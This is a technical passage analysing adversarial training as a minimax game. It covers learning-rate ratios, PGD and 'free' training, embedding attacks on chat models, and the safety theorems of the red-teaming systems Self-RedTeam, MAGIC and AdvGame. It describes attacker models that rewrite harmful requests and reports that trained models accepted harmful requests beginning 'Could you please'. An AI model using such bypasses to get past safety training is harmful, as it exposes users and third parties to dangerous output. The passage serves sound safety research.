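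For example, suppose the second firm in von Stackelberg's market adjusts so quickly that it always produces its best reply, (1 − q₁)/2. The first firm's ordinary profit gradient is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, so the firm settles at q₁ = 1/3, the Cournot output. If the gradient includes the second firm's reaction, it becomes 1/2 − q₁, and the first firm produces 1/2, the Stackelberg leader's output. So a red-teaming scheme whose rewards are not exact opposites, such as that of Paulus and colleagues, doesn't approximate a Stackelberg game just because its attacker learns faster.

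### How long training takes when the attacker's problem is easy

The theorems about τ\* don't bound how long training takes from a distant starting point. Such bounds exist if the loss f is concave in y, so that any local maximum for the follower is also a global one. Under this condition, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, allow any smooth dependence on x but require the follower's strategies to form a convex and bounded set.

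Their strongest result is for losses that are *strongly* concave in y, meaning the downward curvature is at least some μ > 0. Let κ be the maximum rate at which the gradient of f can change, divided by μ. With a learning-rate ratio of order κ², the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a point where the slope of φ is at most ε grows no faster than κ²/ε². Halving ε therefore raises the bound fourfold.

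The proof relies on the follower's best response moving at most κ times as far as the leader does. If the leader is slow enough, the follower's updates reduce its distance from the best response faster than the leader's movement can increase it. The leader's gradient is then accurate enough, on average over the run, to reduce φ.

If f is concave but not strongly concave, the best response can jump even when the leader moves very little, so the proof tracks the follower's shortfall in loss instead of its distance from the best response. The guaranteed convergence is much slower. The required ratio is of order 1/ε⁴ and the bound on steps is of order 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies that bound by 64. Lin and colleagues cite nested methods with a bound close to 1/ε³, but these are more complicated to run.

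Two limits of these results matter for a safety argument. A point where φ is nearly flat may still be a poor local solution. Also, the theorems apply to weights drawn at random from the whole run, and the final weights may be worse. Lin and colleagues note that drawing at random is standard in such proofs, while developers usually stop when the training curve levels off.

Neural network losses are not generally concave in the attack, but a large enough penalty on the attack can make the attacker's problem strongly concave. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty proportional to the squared distance the attacker moves each image. They compared a learning-rate ratio of 20 with equal learning rates and an inner loop of 20 steps. The unequal rates gave higher test accuracy for the same training time on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. The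 theory doesn't cover attacks without such a penalty, and the comparison didn't measure how close either method came to the worst-case loss.

### Evidence from image generators

Most evidence on how τ affects larger networks comes from generative adversarial networks, where the generator leads and the discriminator follows. Fiez and Ratliff trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They kept the generator's initial learning rate fixed and ran each setting three times. They judged the images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators.

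In the best-performing configuration for CIFAR-10, the average distance after 300,000 updates was 22.4 with equal learning rates, 18.5 with τ = 2, 17.7 with τ = 4 and 18.5 with τ = 8. For CelebA, the distances were 5.72, 5.00, 4.95 and 5.21. On both datasets, τ = 4 gave the lowest distance, and raising it to 8 undid part of the gain.

The same pattern appeared in a game with one parameter for each player. Training converged faster with a ratio of τ = 8 than with τ = 16, although at τ = 8 it still circled a little as it converged. Once τ is large, the Schur complement sets the speed of the slowest part of training, and raising τ further doesn't increase that speed.

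It isn't clear how well these experiments test the theorems. The image generators were trained with a loss that is not zero-sum and an optimiser, RMSprop, that the proofs don't strictly cover. We also can't tell from image quality whether the discriminator had reached its best response or whether training had found a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. The results support tuning τ, but a better score at τ = 4 is not evidence that τ exceeds τ\*.

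### What a higher learning rate can't fix

A high ratio can make training unstable when the steps are not small. In the game with τ\* = 2, if the leader's learning rate γ is 0.1, the origin is stable only for ratios between about 2.2 and 44. Above 44, the follower overshoots its best response by more at each step. To use a higher ratio τ, the developer can reduce γ roughly in proportion to 1/τ, but then the leader needs more steps to cover the same distance.

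For f = xy, no learning-rate ratio makes training converge. Both f_xx and f_yy are zero, so the theorems don't apply, and the eigenvalues are ±i√τ. With very small steps, the players move around an ellipse of constant τx² + y². With simultaneous steps of finite size, this quantity grows by a factor of 1 + τγ² each step. At γ = 0.1, that is 1% per step for equal learning rates and 25% for τ = 25, so a faster follower makes training diverge sooner.

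If the attack is limited to |y| ≤ 1, the worst-case loss becomes |x|, and an exact inner maximisation returns y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. The leader then moves x towards 0 by γ at each step and ends up within γ of it. With a fast follower, training still cycles, but for small steps the limit on y keeps |x| at or below about 1/√τ once the run has settled. A learning-rate ratio of τ = 100 therefore keeps the worst-case loss below about 0.1, compared with 1 for equal learning rates. This is consistent with the theorem of Lin and colleagues, which covers this game and guarantees only that some of the weights visited are good.

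Penalising the follower for large y also stops the cycling. Fiez and Ratliff show that adding −½μy² to the loss, with μ > 0, makes the origin stable at every ratio. But the penalty restrains the attacker. With μ = 1 and x = 0.1, the penalised attacker chooses y = 0.1 and causes a loss of 0.01, excluding the penalty, while an unpenalised attacker limited to |y| ≤ 1 can cause a loss of 0.1.

Even when a high ratio removes a spurious stable point, training may not reach anything better. In ½x² + xy + ¼y², suppose again that y can range from −1 to 3. With a very high ratio, the follower moves quickly to one end of this range. At y = 3 the leader lowers x, but the follower stays there until x falls below −1.5, when its gradient changes sign. The follower then moves to y = −1 and stays there until the leader has raised x above 0.5, after which it returns to y = 3 and the cycle repeats forever.

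During each swing, x passes the leader's best choice of −½, where the worst-case loss is 0.875, but at x = 0.5 the worst-case loss is 3.875. This is higher than the 2.25 at the spurious point, so a developer who stops at the wrong moment releases a less safe model than equal learning rates would have produced. The developer can at least see the cycling in the training curve, whereas the spurious point looked successful. An inner maximisation that compared both ends of the range would switch attacks at x = −½ and keep the leader close to that value.

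A fast follower can also settle permanently on the wrong attack. Jin and colleagues use the loss f = 0.2xy − cos y to show that a global Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a critical point. If x ranges from −1 to 1 and y from −2π to 2π, the leader's best choice is x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π are equally good and the worst-case loss is 1.

If the follower starts near y = π, the leader lowers the loss by reducing x until x = −1. The follower stays on its own peak throughout, whatever the ratio of learning rates. The recorded loss falls to about 0.39, but an attack near y = −π would now cause a loss of about 1.65. Both players have settled and the follower is at a local maximum, yet the best-response gap is about 1.26. A faster follower doesn't close this gap because it would still have to pass through weaker attacks to reach the stronger one.

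Jin and colleagues prove that a global Stackelberg equilibrium is also a local one if, for every x, each local maximum for the follower is a global maximum and the loss is strongly concave around it. This condition rules out the problem above. A developer who relies on the local theorems in a safety argument needs some reason to believe that the attacker's search problem meets this condition.

### How hard is the general problem?

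A different method might avoid these problems, but results in complexity theory limit how good a general method can be. At an approximate local solution, neither player can gain appreciably by a small permitted move. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding such a solution is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, when the loss need not be convex in the leader's strategy.

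Their proof uses coupled constraints, meaning that one player's choice affects what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the players' coupled constraints differ, the problem is PPAD-hard even if the loss is linear in each player's strategy. With separate constraints on each player, problems with such losses are convex-concave and easy to solve, so the difficulty here comes from the coupling.

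Safety training usually has separate limits for the attacker and the model, since the permitted attacks don't depend on the model's weights. But separate limits don't make the problem easy for more complicated losses. The 2026 result of Bernasconi and co-authors, which Soleymani and colleagues cite, covers quadratic losses on a box, where the limits are separate. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows hardness for CLS, a class contained in PPAD, with separate limits in only two dimensions.

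All these results rest on the unproven assumption that the classes contain problems with no fast solution. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) instead bounds the number of queries, or requests for information about the loss at chosen points. Such bounds don't require an assumption about complexity classes, but they apply only to methods that learn about the loss through queries.

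Hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular training run may still succeed quickly. They also don't contradict the theorems about τ\*, which describe how training behaves near an equilibrium but not how long it takes to get there.

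## How does robustness training use an inner maximisation?

In robustness training, the follower attacks one image at a time, so its search is small enough for a developer to run inside every step of the leader's training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the version that most later work builds on.

Let a be an image, b its correct label, y a perturbation, and ℓ(x; a + y, b) the loss of a classifier with weights x. The worst-case loss is

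φ(x) = the average over images of max ℓ(x; a + y, b),

where every entry of y must lie between −ε and ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and pick a random permitted y for each.
2. Repeat K times, with x fixed: y ← clip(y + α sign(∇ᵧℓ), −ε, ε).
3. Update the weights once, with y fixed: x ← x − γ ∇ₓℓ, averaged over the batch.

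The sign function moves every pixel by the same amount α, and clipping brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. This search is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), although the attacker is increasing the loss. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a round needs K + 1 gradients, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 for CIFAR-10 and K = 40 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

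Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The adversarially trained network scored 50.0% against the 7-step attack used in training, so that attack missed errors that the 20-step attack found on at least 4.2% of the images.

To gauge how close such a search comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but they concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. This is good evidence about one kind of search, but it doesn't bound the best-response gap.

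### Why the leader can treat the attack as fixed

The weight update treats y as a constant, even though y came from a search that depends on x. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, explains when this is legitimate. Suppose the permitted attacks form a closed and bounded set, and ∇ₓf exists and varies continuously with x and y. Let Y\*(x) be the set of best responses to x. The slope of φ in a direction d is then

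φ′(x; d) = max over y in Y\*(x) of d · ∇ₓf(x, y).

If there is only one best response y\*, this reduces to ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*). The same shortcut makes a fast follower sufficient in zero-sum games, where it relied on the follower's gradient being zero at a best response. Danskin's theorem also covers attacks at the edge of the permitted set, where that gradient may not be zero.

This saves a lot of computation, because the developer doesn't have to differentiate through the K search steps or invert the follower's matrix of second derivatives. But neural networks don't fully meet the conditions, because many contain units with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

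A search that stops at a local maximum is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues reply that the attack it finds is still the best one within some smaller set, so the update makes progress against that set. But this progress does not always reduce the worst-case loss. In the game f = 0.2xy − cos y, the leader lowered the loss on one peak while the worst-case loss rose on another.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a poor attack can also stop training altogether. Suppose f = xy with |y| ≤ 1. If the search returns y = 0, the leader's gradient is zero and the weights x don't change. If x is 0.5, it stays there, and the worst-case loss remains 0.5.

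### What goes wrong when attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues also stated a stronger corollary, which *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) showed to be false. The corollary was that for any best response, even one of several, stepping against the gradient ∇ₓf lowers φ unless that gradient is zero.

The original proof shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. This holds for a smooth function, but φ can have a kink where several attacks are equally strong, and at a kink it can rise in both directions. In the game f = xy with |y| ≤ 1, where φ = |x|, every y is a best response at x = 0. If the search returns y = 1, the update lowers x below 0 and the worst-case loss rises.

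In that example the leader was already at its best choice. With two weights, the same error can prevent an available improvement. Let f = x₂ + 3x₁y with |y| ≤ 1, so that φ = x₂ + 3|x₁|, and start at x₁ = 0. If the search returns y = 1, the gradient with respect to (x₁, x₂) is (3, 1). A step with learning rate γ lowers x₂ by γ but moves x₁ to −3γ, so φ rises by 8γ, however small γ is. Lowering x₂ alone would have reduced φ.

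Latorre and colleagues' remedy, *Danskin's Descent Direction* (DDi), uses several best responses at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the two-weight example, y = 1 and y = −1 give the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and stepping against their average, (0, 1), lowers φ.

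Ties, or near ties, seem common. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search and found many separate attacks with almost the same loss. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, reports the same pattern in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. These similar losses make the search look reliable, but they also make the corollary unreliable. A near tie can be enough to make a step raise φ. In the example, if x₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the best response is unique, but the step overshoots the kink and raises φ by 0.74.

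This may not harm training much. In the example, the next best response is y = −1, which brings x₁ back to 0, and after two steps φ is 2γ lower than at the start. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Latorre and colleagues, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with the common combination of ReLU units and batch normalisation, which they say current theory can't explain. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. DDi also needs more computation, because a round with M separate K-step attacks, each needing its own weight gradient, takes M(K + 1) gradient computations.

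A developer therefore can't cite Danskin's theorem as proof that each update made the model safer. The developer has to measure φ, or the best available estimate of it, during training.

### Updating the weights and the attack in one pass

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed the inner loop. A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together, so their method uses it for both updates:

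x ← x − γ ∇ₓℓ
y ← clip(y + ε sign(∇ᵧℓ), −ε, ε)

The method computes both gradients at the old values of x and y, as in simultaneous play. To give the attacker more than one step, it trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total work constant. The last perturbation becomes the starting point for the next batch.

Here the players move at the same time but at different speeds. One attack step can move a pixel from the centre of its range to the limit, while the weights change only slightly. "Free" training is therefore closer to gradient descent-ascent with a fast follower than to play at τ = 1.

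Shafahi and colleagues compared it with the nested method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of test images the model classifies correctly after a 20-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
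| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nested, K = 7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free, m = 8 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nested, K = 2 | 67.9% | 17.1% | 2,053 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nested, K = 7 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

With m = 8, free training matched or slightly beat the nested method in about a seventh of the time. The measured slowdown from nesting on CIFAR-10 fits the rule of thumb in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that K attack steps make training about K times slower. Because free training is faster, Shafahi and colleagues could train a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, in about two days on four graphics processors. The classifier kept 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. Free training is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

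These results suggest that a robust leader does not require a full inner maximisation during training. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 still rose with more attack steps per image, from 33.9% at m = 2 to 46.8% at m = 8. The evidence that free training works comes from attacks on the finished, frozen network. These attacks are themselves inner maximisations, so they treat the classifier as the leader even though training did not.

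### Should the attacker and the classifier have the same loss?

A classifier's users care whether it gets the label right. Because that outcome is either right or wrong, with nothing in between, it gives no useful gradient. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it is a sound way to reduce errors.

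*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same reasoning doesn't work for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily cause an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 2.21 against 0.71, but the classifier still gets the label right. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

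The BETA attack instead maximises the *margin*, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The classifier mislabels the input when the margin is positive. BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The classifier then trains on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so with ten steps per search, a weight update needs about 91 gradient computations instead of 11.

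In their CIFAR-10 experiments, BETA's main benefit came late in training. Ordinary PGD training suffers from *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then declines. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training, while the BETA-trained network's fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so BETA mainly helps developers who release the final checkpoint. When used to evaluate robustness, a 30-step BETA attack gave an accuracy within 0.17 percentage points of that measured by AutoAttack, a slower, standard set of four attacks.

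Robey and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that training both sides on cross-entropy voids all guarantees about the resulting classifier. If the inner maximisation were exact, the largest cross-entropy would bound the error at every permitted perturbation, including those the attacker missed, so reducing it would still limit the worst-case error, though the bound may be very loose. Their objection is stronger against using a cross-entropy attack to measure robustness, because when the attack misses a perturbation that causes an error, the test counts a success for the classifier.

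Separate losses also make training a general-sum game. BETA training still holds the attack fixed when it updates the weights, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, since the attacker isn't maximising the loss that the leader minimises.

### Attacks on a language model's embeddings

Prompts consist of discrete words and word pieces called tokens, so an attacker can't change a prompt by arbitrarily small amounts. R2D2, an early training method for chat models by Mazeika and colleagues, instead searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes a harmful reply more likely. Each search takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes.

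In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. They let the attacker shift each embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model, and search with ten signed gradient steps. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and they report that a whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

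The attacker tries to make a particular harmful reply more likely. The model learns, under that attack, to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to stay useful. A second version, CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations with a loss that penalises drift from the original model. In both versions, the attacker's and the model's losses are again not exact opposites. Xhonneux and colleagues left for future work an attack that aims directly to make the refusal less likely.

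They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with three kinds of attack made of real text. In one of these attacks, an attacker model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. It succeeded 10% of the time on Zephyr-7B, compared with 40% on the R2D2 version, and it still succeeded often on two other models. The small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

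The inner attack appears to cause the gains, since the same fine-tuning without it gave no robustness. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the gains carry over to real prompts. The training attacker can shift existing embeddings but can't add tokens, so text added to a prompt lies outside its permitted set, and φ doesn't bound the harm from it. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that it rests on four data points.

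They also found a weakness that can be exploited without optimisation. Their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but accept the same requests when they began with "Could you please". This happened with both harmful and harmless requests.

Later work keeps the embedding attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) again combines a loss under the strongest perturbation that PGD finds with a loss that preserves usefulness. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which trains against an adversary that maximises a reconstruction error, uses a method that needs less compute and is closer to free training. It carries one set of attacks over from batch to batch and updates them with only three optimisation steps on each. The paper calls this unprincipled,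 because the adversary might get stuck at a local extremum during training, making its loss useless. For evaluation it therefore starts new attacks on every batch and runs them for longer.

### A control problem in which alternating training fails

Robust reinforcement learning trains a controller against an adversary that disturbs the system. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied the linear-quadratic case, in which the system responds linearly and the objective is quadratic. They found that greedily alternating between updates to the controller and the adversary can make the system unstable. To avoid this, they used a double loop that solves the adversary's problem before each controller update. They proved that this method converges to the optimum if the initial controller can already withstand the adversary.

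A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the state s start at 1 and become (1 − x + y)s at each step, where x is the strength of the controller's correction and y the strength of the adversary's push. Each step costs (1 + x² − 3y²)s², so the adversary pays for pushing. As long as the state shrinks, the total cost is

f(x, y) = (1 + x² − 3y²) / (1 − (1 − x + y)²).

Without an adversary, the best controller is x = 0.618, which shrinks the state to 38% of its size at every step. If the developer freezes this controller and trains the adversary, the cost rises with y and grows without bound as y approaches 0.618, where the state stops shrinking. The game has an equilibrium near x = 0.82 and y = 0.27, with a worst-case cost of 1.82. But φ(x) is finite only for x between about 0.71 and 1.13, which excludes the first controller.

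The alternating method fails even from a better starting point. If the controller begins at x = 0.75 and the players take turns giving full best responses, x oscillates with growing amplitude. After eight controller updates, x is 0.697, and the adversary's next reply destabilises the system. A controller that takes small steps down the slope of φ from 0.75 reaches 0.82. Both methods compute the adversary's exact best response, but the alternating controller optimises fully against the last attack, as if the adversary would not reply.

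*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang et al., 2022) makes the controller an explicit leader and trains it with a policy gradient based on Stackelberg learning dynamics. It also restrains the adversary, adjusting the restraint so that the controller faces progressively harder conditions. In the example above, raising the adversary's penalty from 3 to 5 makes the worst-case cost at x = 0.618 finite. The leader's best choice against this weaker adversary is x = 0.725, inside the range where the developer can safely restore the original penalty.

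*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also uses a leader-follower formulation, because ordinary adversarial training was unstable with several agents. It attributes the improvement partly to giving the policy priority over the attack and partly to a smoother optimisation problem, so the gain in stability can't be credited to the order of play alone.

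## What do the safety theorems for automated red-teaming prove?

In automated red-teaming, the attacker is a language model that can send the chat model any text. In an early version, the *Red Teaming Game*, Ma and colleagues (2023) modelled conversations between attacker models and a defended model and looked for a Nash equilibrium between them.

Three later systems train both sides with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, a judge rates it, and an update makes highly rated text more likely.

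| System | Source | Weights | Updates | Main payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | One model plays both roles | Concurrent | Zero-sum |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | Separate models | Alternating, 15 steps each | Zero-sum |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | Separate models | Concurrent | Not zero-sum |

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC each prove that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. The proofs are short, but each depends on a premise that is very hard to establish for a real model.

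### Self-RedTeam and the perfect attacker

In Self-RedTeam, the network receives a seed request, harmful or harmless, with an instruction to rewrite it as the attacker. It then receives the rewritten prompt with an instruction to answer as the defender. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged. WildGuard, a classifier trained to moderate chat, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

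The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward from the game is the exact negative of the defender's. Smaller reward terms outside this zero-sum part keep both roles to a set format and penalise the attacker for turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse. At each training step, the current network plays a batch of games against itself, and the update uses the results from both roles.

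The theorem concerns a simplified version of this game. Written as a loss f for the defender, an unsafe reply costs 1, a safe reply costs 0 or less, and a refusal costs exactly 0, because it is safe but not useful. Suppose that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, with defender x\* and attacker y\*. Then

φ(x\*) = f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(refuse everything, y\*) = 0.

The first equality holds because the attacker is playing a best response, so it already causes the worst-case loss. The inequality holds because the defender is also playing a best response and can't gain by refusing everything. If any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and cause a loss of 1. Since φ(x\*) is at most 0, no prompt draws an unsafe reply.

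A developer can satisfy the premise about refusals by choosing a suitable reward, but the premise about the attacker is much harder to satisfy because y\* has to be a best response among all possible prompts. If the attacker falls short of the worst case by g, the same steps give only φ(x\*) ≤ g. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will converge to one.

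The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models normally draw their replies at random. Wen and colleagues object that when replies are random, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. For example, suppose a perfect answer has a loss of −1, a refusal has a loss of 0, and an unsafe answer has a loss of 1. A defender that answers a prompt perfectly half the time and unsafely the other half has an expected loss of 0 on that prompt, the same as if it always refused.

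Suppose a refusal is the best possible reply to a second prompt. If the attacker always sends the second prompt and the defender always refuses it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Switching to the first prompt wouldn't help the attacker, and the defender's replies to the first prompt don't affect its payoff because it never receives that prompt. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would reply unsafely to the first prompt half the time.

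A smaller problem is how Liu and colleagues handle the rewards outside the zero-sum part. They treat these rewards as constraints on what each player may do, and state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But their proof compares the equilibrium with an attacker who always sends the same bad prompt and a defender who refuses everything, and the constraints forbid both. The proof can be repaired by using an attacker who sends that prompt only when the seed is of the same kind, and a defender who refuses harmful prompts but gives safe answers to harmless ones.

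### MAGIC and the perfect defender

MAGIC begins by training the attacker on examples of rewritten requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternates between the two models every 15 steps, starting with the defender. The reward comes from Qwen3Guard, another moderation classifier.

Wen and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the defender's reply to be optimal after every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This requirement rules out the example above, because a defender that can answer perfectly half the time would do better to answer perfectly every time.

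The proof handles each prompt separately. By assumption, a refusal or some other safe fallback is always available, with a loss of 0 or less. An optimal defender uses only the replies with the lowest available loss, so these also have a loss of 0 or less, which is how the paper defines safety. A lowest loss must also exist, which is guaranteed if the number of possible replies is finite.

The definition of the equilibrium requires the attacker to be optimal too, but the proof never uses that requirement, so the theorem would hold even if the attacker sent random text. In effect, it proves that a defender who gives the best reply to every prompt gives a safe reply to every prompt, as long as the reward ranks some safe reply above all unsafe ones.

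Wen and colleagues are right that MAGIC's conclusion is stronger than Self-RedTeam's, since it covers every reply the defender might give, not just the average. But its premise is also much stronger and nearly contains the conclusion. Self-RedTeam's theorem at least explains what an attacker contributes, because a perfect attacker would expose any unsafe reply. MAGIC's theorem gives no reason to train an attacker, except as a practical way to find prompts on which the defender still needs work.

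The reward in MAGIC satisfies the assumption about a safe fallback. A harmless reply earns 1 and a harmful one loses 1, and the defender gains or loses another 0.5 depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. Refusing therefore earns 1.5 on a harmful request and 0.5 on a harmless one, while a reply that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe scores −0.5 at best. Because the reward is positive exactly when Qwen3Guard labels the reply safe, "safe" in the theorem means "labeled safe by Qwen3Guard".

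MAGIC's objective makes the defender the follower, so the alternating schedule doesn't give the developer an inner maximisation for φ(x). After 15 defender steps, the recorded loss reflects how well the defender does after adapting to this attacker. To estimate φ(x), the developer would have to freeze the defender and train the attacker until it stopped improving, which may take far more than 15 steps.

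During a conversation, the agent Han and Zhu propose anticipates the attacker's best replies by simulating how an attack might continue. Their framework doesn't supply a training schedule for the weights either.

### AdvGame and the uncertain prompt

Paulus and colleagues train two separate models at the same time. A language model acts as judge by picking the better of two outputs, because they argue that such models are better at comparing outputs than at scoring them, which they do unreliably. For harmful seeds, the judge picks the reply that deflects better by offering safe information on a related subject. For harmless seeds, it picks the more helpful reply. These preferences are reversed for the attacker, and a rewritten prompt that changes the meaning of its seed always loses to one that preserves it.

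The game also penalizes each model for drifting away from its starting version. Paulus and colleagues argue that, with this penalty, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but their argument does not show that this equilibrium is safe. If each model is a table of probabilities, the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and the penalty gives each of these a single solution. Once the defender is fixed, the attacker's problem also has a single solution.

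The penalty in fact prevents complete safety at this equilibrium. The defender's best strategy gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × exp(reward / β),

where β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.1 in the experiments. If a safe reply has a reward 1 higher than an unsafe one, its relative odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the original model answered some prompt unsafely 70% of the time. At equilibrium, about one reply in 9,400 would still be unsafe, and a patient attacker could keep asking. MAGIC sets the weight of this penalty to zero, so its theorem doesn't face this difficulty.

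Another problem is that the defender's ideal strategy depends on whether the seed was harmful, but the trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, has to infer this. If the same prompt can come from either kind of seed, the best reply depends on how often each kind leads to it, which depends on the attacker. The defender's problem then can't be solved separately from the attacker's, so the argument for a unique equilibrium fails.

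This is the same situation as the student and the poisoner who send identical questions. It is likely to arise in practice because AdvGame rewards its attacker for making harmful requests look harmless and harmless requests look harmful. MAGIC's refusal reward depends on the seed in the same way, but its safety theorem still holds because a refusal scores above zero and an unsafe reply scores below zero whichever seed the prompt came from.

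### What can sampled prompts establish?

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token prompts. Self-RedTeam uses 26,000 seed requests and MAGIC uses 30,000. Training can include only a tiny fraction of the prompts that either theorem covers, so any claim about the rest has to be based on statistics or on how the network generalises.

Sampling can support a claim about the defender's average failure rate. Suppose a developer freezes both models after training, draws 3,000 new prompts from the attacker and finds no unsafe replies. The developer can then be 95% confident that the defender fails on less than about 0.1% of the prompts this attacker sends.

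A bound on the average failure rate gives little information about any single prompt. If the average is at most δ and the attacker sends a particular prompt with probability p, the failure rate on that prompt is at most δ/p. With δ = 0.001 and a prompt that the attacker sends once in a million attempts, this bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 1. A real attacker who discovers that prompt can send it every time.

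Sampling can therefore support MAGIC's premise, that the defender is optimal at every prompt, only for prompts that the training attacker sends often. For Self-RedTeam, sampling can confirm that the defender does at least as well against the current attacker as a model that refuses everything, but it can't rule out a better attacker.

Generalisation may make training more effective than these bounds suggest, because an update on one prompt also changes the replies to similar prompts, but only experiments can show how much. Each theorem implies that a model which still gives unsafe replies, as the judge defines them, has not reached the equilibrium it describes. All three systems produced models that still gave such replies, in many cases frequently, which is fairly clear evidence that those models had not reached these equilibria.

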